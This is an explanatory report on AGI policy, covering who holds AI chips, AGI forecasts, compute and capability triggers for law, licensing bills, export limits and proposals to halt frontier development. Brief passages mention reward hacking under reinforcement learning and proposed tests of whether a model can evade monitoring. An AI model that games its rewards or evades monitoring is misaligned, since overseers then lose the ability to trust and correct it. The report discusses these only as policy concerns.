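# Policy for imminent AGI: who may use AI chips, how to tax AI labour, and who should control superintelligence

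## What AGI is, and why chips, taxes and control become urgent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well as they do it. In an accountant's office, an AGI could keep the books, answer clients' letters, learn the new tax rules and train the next recruit, whereas a narrow system might only read receipts. By most accounts, no system can do all this yet. If one were about to arrive, a government would face three decisions: who may own and use the chips it runs on, how to raise revenue when companies pay for AI instead of hiring people, and whether few people or many should control still stronger systems. Some relevant rules, such as American export controls on AI chips, are already law, but most of the others are still bills or ideas as of December 2026.

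Definitions of AGI vary in ways that matter for policy. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) defines it as human-level performance across all cognitive tasks. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) requires only that AI systems match or exceed humans in most economically useful cognitive work. An AI could meet this second definition, and disrupt the labour market and public finances, while still failing at tasks nobody pays for. Neither definition includes physical work, though Korinek separately assumes that capable robots would follow soon after AGI.

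Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, and a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in science, law and business strategy too.

### Training, inference and AI labour

Developers create or improve a model by training it, which means running a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text or other data well. Training a chatbot takes weeks and a vast amount of text, before any customer uses it. Inference is running the finished model, for example to draft a letter when a user asks for one.

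Companies measure model use in tokens, which are small units of text or other data, and usually bill by the token. A short common word such as "cat" is typically one token, while a long or rare word splits into several. *Position*, a paper on taxing AI use (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), points out that the same sentence can yield different token counts in different models and languages. A token is therefore a much less consistent unit than a litre or a kilowatt-hour.

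AI labour is work that a company has AI systems do instead of paying people to do it. A shop that replaces its bookkeeper with a subscription to an AI bookkeeping service is buying AI labour.

Many developers keep their models' parameters secret and sell access to the models. Others publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight. A dental practice could download such a model and run it on its own computers without asking the developer, and no government or company can recall the copies afterwards. Most Chinese AI companies release their best models this way, according to *China’s AI runs on American chips*, an article from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours.

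### What the strongest models can do in late 2026

Negele and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 frontier models, the most capable at the time, could already reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and restructure whole codebases. But they invented facts, failed to notice a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo and could not reliably run a small vending-machine business.

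The frontier has moved a long way since. During 2026 the American developer Anthropic built Claude Mythos, which 80,000 Hours describes as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns. The best Chinese models now score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Customers are paying for the results: Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank. OpenAI serves around one billion users, by the count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.)

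The old weaknesses have shrunk but remain. The models of late 2026 still state falsehoods with confidence and misread some pictures that most people find easy. Much of the remaining gap to AGI seems to be in reliability over a whole job. Forecasters disagree widely about how fast that gap is closing.

### How companies make and sell AI chips

All of this runs on AI chips, high-end processors made for data centres, not phones or laptops. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost about $34,000, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

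Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, and its chips provided over 66% of the computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own. Most of these companies own no factories and send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC packages each processor with high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of that memory. The factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines. Huawei, which supplied roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, is the main exception, because export controls restricted its access to TSMC and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

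The finished chips go mostly to large technology companies, which install them in data centres. Several of these firms are cloud companies, which rent computing power to others, so a laboratory can build a frontier model while owning almost no chips.

Money alone does not speed up chip production. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI, but a new chip factory takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer, as CNAS reports. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. Manufacturers have reason to be careful about expanding, because repeated booms and busts cut the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones.

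Output still grows quickly by the standards of most industries. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate for two more years, chips sold in those two years would make up more than four-fifths of it, so a rule that covered only new chips would soon reach most of the world's compute. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing power, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations.)

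### Why compute is easier to regulate than software or ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper by nineteen researchers, makes the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. The case rests partly on the physical size of AI clusters. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs 2,500 servers and more than 25 megawatts, before cooling. A company can hardly assemble that without power contracts, building permits and a very large building. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed and memory, but they can't measure a research team's talent that way.

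Hardware is also easy to withhold. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip fully occupied by one company can't be used by another. Neither is true of a published algorithm or a file of parameters, which can be copied for almost nothing while the original stays in place. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. The chip supply chain is also short, so a rule that binds TSMC, ASML and a few designers covers nearly every advanced chip before it is sold.

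The argument has limits, several of which its proponents concede. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same research, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues tell readers to be suspicious because several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. They also note that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability, and that some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundredth as much training compute as a model like GPT-4. Inference, which means running a trained model, is a bigger gap because one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, which are far easier to hide than a training cluster. Controlling compute is therefore much more effective against someone who wants to train a new frontier model than against someone who has downloaded an existing one.

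There may also be a deadline for governing AI through chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, accepts that chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but warns that chip-making will not stay concentrated indefinitely. The on-chip meters and similar devices that a treaty would need might take eighteen months to four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely. Ansari estimates that the opportunity to govern AI this way will last about as long.

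### Who holds the world's compute

Researchers compare chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", based on the peak number of simple operations each can perform. The unit is rough because real performance depends on the task. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%, less than any one of the top American owners.

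Ownership and use are separate matters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, even when an AI laboratory has them running day and night. Estimates of use for December 2025, also from Epoch AI, give another picture:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
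| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million. Google's holding implies a world total near 20 million, so the five used under a third of all AI compute. Much of the rest ran advertising, search and cloud customers' work.

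AI compute is just as concentrated by country. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and counts the chips China makes itself. Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe hosts about 5%.

Figures for China need particular care because they measure different things. The 5% above counts the chips Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones, while the 10% is an estimate of where chips went. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, and its middle figure of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts these rented chips at about a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026, and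 a third of the supply suitable for training the most advanced models. These gaps and differences help explain why estimates of the American lead vary. The customs-based shares imply a factor of about seven and 80,000 Hours gives sixteen, though both put the United States far ahead.

### Wages, profits and the income of the state

Economists divide national income into the labour share, which goes to people for their work, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of companies, buildings, machines and other property. For example, a firm with $100 left after paying for materials might pay $60 in wages and keep $40 for its owners, so the labour share is 60%. If it then replaced half its staff with AI services that cost $10, wages would fall to $30 and the owners would receive $60. If the AI company's $10 were all profit, the labour share would halve to 30%, although the firm would produce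 as much as before.

Governments lose revenue from this because taxes on labour are their largest source of revenue, as Irwin and colleagues report, and because they generally tax labour at higher rates than capital to encourage innovation. Suppose the state in the example takes 30% of wages and 20% of profits. It collected $26 before the change and collects $23 after it, or only $21 if the AI company books its profit in a tax haven. People without wages also buy less, which lowers sales tax revenue, and some will need public support.

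Whether AGI would do this to a whole economy depends on how completely it can replace people. Korinek explains the mechanism with a simple model. In the industrial age, output depends on technology, capital and labour, written *Y = A F(K, L)*. Labour is scarce, which is why wages in advanced countries rose so far. With AGI and capable robots, this becomes *Y = A F(K, L + M)*, where *M* stands for machines that do the same work as people. A worker can then earn no more than a machine costs for the same job, and companies can keep adding machines.

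The conclusion follows from the assumption of perfect substitution, which many people doubt. According to Irwin and colleagues, the prevailing view among AI researchers is that AI will create jobs and raise wages. They reply that the gains may come late. In Britain between about 1790 and 1830, real wages stagnated while output per worker climbed. A government facing forty years of that would need another source of revenue long before wages rose.

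The three decisions arise together because chips largely determine who can build AGI, AGI moves income from workers to owners, and whoever controls the strongest systems may gain power over everyone else. Irwin and colleagues would tax AI use based on token counts verified by cloud companies, and a regulator would ask the same companies about large training runs. A state that depends on a few AI companies for revenue also has less reason to listen to its citizens, a danger Irwin and colleagues compare to that in oil states such as Venezuela and Saudi Arabia. Their claim that most people in such states live in abject poverty is hard to believe of Saudi Arabia, but their point about incentives does not depend on it. Heim and colleagues warn that centralised control of compute invites abuse by regulators, governments and companies, so a chip rule written for safety could also affect who controls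 superintelligence.

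## Judging when AGI is close enough to act

Chip rules, new taxes and limits on superintelligence all take time to prepare, so a government has to start before it knows whether AGI is coming. It can consult forecasts, measurements of AI systems and reports from inside AI companies, but in late 2026 these sources conflict.

### Why the forecasts differ

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In November 2026 he gave a provisional estimate of 65% for minimal AGI before 2028, the news site Digg reported.

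*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates from a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events). The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI does come, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, which makes the overall chances about 20% and 40%. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

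The panel's definition is much stricter than Legg's. It requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and to be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI as good as an ordinary bookkeeper, paralegal and translator might count as minimal AGI, but it would fail the panel's test if the best trial lawyers could still beat it, even though it could take a great many jobs.

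Definitions explain only part of the gap, and much of the disagreement must be about how fast AI will advance. Legg also describes a "full AGI" that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and expects it three to six years after the minimal kind. That is arguably a higher standard than the panel's, yet his forecast falls in the early or middle 2030s, some 15 years before the panel's middle year. The forecasting group Sentinel gives 2039 as its median for superintelligence, assuming no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown. It therefore expects something well beyond AGI a decade before the panel expects AGI.

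The panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. In the same survey, conducted in April and May 2026, its members predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median answers were between three and four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

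### What the measurements show

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means that the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and a lower value means better predictions.

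In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well the company's models predicted a test set drawn from its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models were as uncertain about each token as if they were choosing among about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely options. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

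METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

METR estimates the jump at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Two indices that combine many tests of finished models show no matching break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so test scores can rise while loss barely moves. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research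 and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work.

The Remote Labor Index bears more directly on jobs. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to dismiss, although the best model still fails on most projects, and freelance projects have clearer briefs than most office work.

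Evidence from ordinary workplaces is less dramatic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's tests predicted.

AI also seems to be speeding up AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic may simply have got a benefit that OpenAI got earlier. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced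 models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025. A government would have years to prepare if this was a one-off jump, but might have only months if each speed-up leads to another. Outsiders can't easily tell which it is, because Anthropic redacted much of the report. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

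### How likely is likely enough

A government can make two errors. It can act too early and burden companies for nothing, or act too late and face AGI unprepared. Let *C* be the cost of acting needlessly, *L* the cost of acting late and *p* the probability that AGI arrives before the government would otherwise be ready. Acting now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the effort is wasted only if AGI doesn't come. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

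*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose building a chip registry would waste $2 billion (*C*) if AGI did not arrive, and lacking one would cost $18 billion (*L*) if it did. The probability threshold for acting is then 2/20, or 10%. At a probability of 15%, the expected cost is $2.7 billion for waiting and $1.7 billion for acting.

Legg's 65% is well above that threshold. The panel's 20% by 2039 is above it too, but only for a measure that would take until 2039 to prepare, and the panel's probability for the next two years must be much lower. A government doesn't have to decide who is right. If it gives Legg's estimate a one-in-six chance of being correct, and assumes that otherwise AGI will not come in time to matter, *p* is still about 11%.

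The bar differs from one measure to another. Slowing down AI development has far greater downsides than keeping a registry, partly because a rival might catch up. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, officials can make *C* as large as they like, which can raise the bar for a slowdown so high that no evidence will meet it.

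### What the rule leaves out

The formula compares acting now with acting too late, but a government can often wait a year and learn more. If *C* = 10, *L* = 90 and *p* = 12%, acting now has an expected loss of 8.8 and acting too late has one of 10.8, so the formula favours acting now. But if it will become clear within a year whether AGI is near, and the loss from a year's delay would be only 40 if it is, then waiting is better, with an expected loss of 4.8.

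Acting now can again become the better choice if the measure is reversible. If the government could repeal it after a year at a loss of 2, the expected loss from acting would fall to about 1.8. A government can easily close a registry, but a company can't recall an open-weight model after publishing it, and a country may never regain a lead it gave up. Governments should therefore require less evidence before adopting measures they can undo.

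Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, argues that some useful measures need a long lead time while others can wait, and would start a chip registry now. China is building its own chip supply chain and the world's stock of chips is growing, so every year of delay makes a future agreement harder to verify. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, argues for leaving detailed superintelligence policy until companies have deployed AGI, when the risks will be clearer and politicians more willing to listen, but also warns that a shock might come too late for governments to respond. A state can act on both concerns by hiring experts and collecting data early, without yet deciding what superintelligence may do.

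### Triggers written into law in advance

Legislators could also agree now on a condition that would trigger the law. That would spare them a long argument during a crisis, when emergency orders might be the only alternative. The condition could be a capability measure, an unemployment rate or a compute threshold, which is the only one of the three already in law.

#### Capability measures

Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance with a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for such limits on 30 November 2026. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), an opinion article, objects that Altman and Brockman named no number, deadline or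 referee and gave the government no role. Voluntary limits may also be legally risky. Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies had agreed to hold back their products.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that it misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the stage that follows, developers reward a model for solving problems or writing working code, and this can make it much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's own index:

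| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

The measure is also easy to game. Developers could adjust training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, with almost no downside, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

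Kaplan still worries that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of what its developers want. Some progress would continue under a cap. In Ivanov's data on 19 open-weight models, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points by which the best open-weight models improved. If the result holds for other models, which is uncertain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, though that might still be worthwhile.

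Kaplan would add tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic already publishes a version of the third. Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). A law could take effect when that share reaches 50%, but a company might stay below that threshold by having an employee formally approve each project and recording it as led by a person.

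Tests of finished models also have problems. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. If the legal limit were 24 hours, lawyers could argue that the model was above or below it. Rules triggered by a model's capabilities can also take effect too late if they cover only released models, because companies use their strongest systems internally first.

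#### Compute thresholds

A regulator can apply a compute threshold before training starts, using the number of chips and the planned length of the run, which isn't possible with a capability test. But compute is a poor guide to ability, and as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without crossing a fixed threshold. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a post in which McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a threshold set at that level would have missed them. A developer could also plan a run to finish just below the threshold, or split the work into several runs if the law counted each one separately.

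#### Unemployment rates

In February 2026, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, was planning a bill with an unemployment trigger. If unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters, grant and loan programmes, regulators and policymakers would have to prioritise employment in their decisions, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*. Others would similarly tie tax rates to unemployment.

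This trigger is hard for any single company to manipulate, and the government already collects the figures. But it is slow. Suppose AI starts to displace workers in January, when unemployment is 4.5%, and the rate then rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. The average for the second quarter is 5.3%, which is too low to qualify. The third and fourth quarters both qualify, so the law takes effect a year after the layoffs began, with unemployment at 6.9%.

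The unemployment figure can also mislead. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so mass early retirement could hide much of the job losses. A recession unrelated to AI could also set off the trigger, as those of 2008 and 2020 would have done. That hardly matters for job support, since people out of work need help whatever the cause. But the trigger would make no sense for chip controls, because a company could build a dangerous model that had not yet displaced any workers.

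### If AI spreads slowly

Some people think this approach overstates the urgency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades. A model may learn to do a job in months, but companies still have to reorganise their work around it, and people and institutions adapt slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be on the scale of electricity's, but also a 35% chance that it would be larger.

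Supporters of this view tend to trust markets over people who work in the industry, as Hanania puts it in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. They found some encouragement in the markets late in 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November, almost the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Infobae. OpenAI replied that its business billings had doubled in the third quarter.

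Slow adoption is a good reason to wait on some measures. If AI displaces workers over 30 years, a government can watch wages and tax receipts and adjust, so acting late does less harm and acting early requires stronger evidence. A new tax on AI labour could then wait for evidence of lost revenue, and even an unemployment trigger might be quick enough.

Slow adoption is a much weaker reason to delay policy on chips and control of superintelligence. A developer can use a powerful model in its own laboratory long before hospitals and law firms adopt it, and one dangerous system could do great harm even if most offices still worked as they do today. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly could therefore reasonably favour postponing a tax on AI labour and still want a chip registry now.

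## Choosing rules on who may own and use AI chips

Rules on AI chips range from annual reporting to a complete halt, and a government can adopt a light rule while it prepares a stricter one. By December 2026, reporting duties and export limits were law in some places, while tradable permits and a halt were only ideas or bills. Most existing rules apply to companies that train or sell large models. In the United States and the European Union, a company can still own any number of AI chips domestically without permission.

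### Reporting

The lightest rule requires companies to tell the government what chips or models they have. A direct version would cover anyone holding more than, say, 10,000 AI chips, and would supply the data for a chip registry. The laws now in force apply to models instead. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and must then assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's threshold is 10²⁶. Its law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

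Reporting is cheap, and it tells officials which companies are near the frontier. But officials learn little from a report on a model about chips that run finished models or sit in a warehouse. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a pollution bill that might unintentionally fill part of that gap. It would make every AI data centre above 50 megawatts report its environmental impact each year. Servers with fewer than 40,000 H100s draw that much power, so the reports would cover nearly every site big enough to train a frontier model.

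### Identity checks on cloud customers

Many AI developers rent their chips, so a rule that covers only owners doesn't apply to them. Identity-check rules require cloud companies to find out who their customers are, as banks must. These checks stop a company that is barred from buying chips from renting them instead, and they identify who is responsible for a large training run.

The United States already has some of these checks. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to run bank-style identity checks on their customers, and to show that those customers check their own customers, according to Scott Alexander's July 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The checks were part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers that rent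 restricted chips in other countries, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Checks on customers take a little time and privacy from honest ones, and dishonest ones can evade them by setting up a shell company or dividing an order. If cloud companies checked only customers who rented more than 1,000 chips, someone could rent 900 from each of five companies and have 4,500 without being checked. To prevent this, the regulator would need to set the limit low or combine the companies' records.

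### Licences to own chips or train models

Under a licensing rule, a company needs permission before it acts. A licence to own chips would apply before the company could do anything dangerous with them, but it would also burden weather services and film studios that own large clusters. A licence to train or release a model would affect fewer companies, but to enforce it the regulator would have to know what each cluster is doing.

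American policy on mandatory licensing is ambiguous. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 explicitly does not authorise it. Yet the government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable and, according to Astral Codex Ten, allowed the model back only after the company promised more safeguards.

Three federal bills would give the government's powers a firmer legal basis. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say the bills all combine a new regulator in the Commerce Department with tests of advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none is law yet. They would regulate models and their developers, so a company could still buy as many chips as it liked.

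The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Outside organisations licensed by the government would also assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or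 seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Representative Lori Trahan revised the bill in November, and Lau and colleagues report plans to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, is a true licensing law because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If they need approval only for release, the requirement comes too late for models they already use internally.

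The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or sold them. A federal centre for AI standards could also enforce limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", a phrase that could cover chips. The bill would also bring civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It has one Republican sponsor. Hashim and colleagues think its main weakness is that most measures would take 18 months to start, although the emergency powers would apply almost at once.

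Licensing burdens companies more than reporting does, because an official can delay a harmless product and because large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. Another bill, the American AI Security Act, limits the delay by giving the government 30 days to review a model, with one possible extension of 30 days. If the government misses the deadline, the developer may go ahead. This protects companies from a slow regulator, but an understaffed regulator would let models through unexamined.

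Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, and barring any company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Google would presumably have to give up either its data centres or its Gemini models. The proposal doesn't yet define an AI company, and Jayapal has not introduced it as a bill.

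### Export limits

Export limits determine which countries' companies may buy chips. They are the strictest chip rules in force, and they have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers, with close allies at the top and China at the bottom, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains. The Trump administration withdrew that rule, and in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments.

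Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each approved chip were equivalent to one H100, the sales would have raised that total by more than 40%. Congress is now considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them to Chinese users, possibly as part of the annual defence bill.

Export limits slow a rival country down, but they reduce chipmakers' sales and give the rival a reason to build its own chips. They also do not restrict dangerous projects at home.

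### Tradable permits under a cap

All the rules so far apply to individual companies or countries, so total compute can keep growing. A cap would limit the total. The government would issue a fixed number of permits, and every AI chip in use would need one.

Suppose a country caps its stock at 10 million H100-equivalents and requires a permit for each. One more chip would earn company A $9,000 a year, while company B has a chip that earns it $5,000. If B sells A a permit for $7,000 a year and switches off that chip, each gains $2,000 a year and the total stays at 10 million. The chips go to whoever earns the most from them, so officials don't have to judge whether a drug company needs them more than a search engine does.

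No country has a cap-and-trade scheme for chips, though the EU has run one for carbon emissions since 2005. A cap would make compute more expensive for everyone, including hospitals and universities. A rich laboratory could buy most of the permits unless the law limits each holder's share. Better algorithms would let companies do more with the same chips, so a fixed cap would slow progress without stopping it. The AI 2040 plan, described in a later section, would auction its permits.

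### A halt

The advocacy group Irreplaceable began a campaign in December to halt all frontier AI development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence.

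Their definition of superintelligence is very broad. WLRN quotes a summary that includes systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". An AI that matches people is AGI by most definitions, so the ban could forbid an AI accountant no better than a human one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose great benefits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he would instead slow development, for example by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied that slowing down is not enough.

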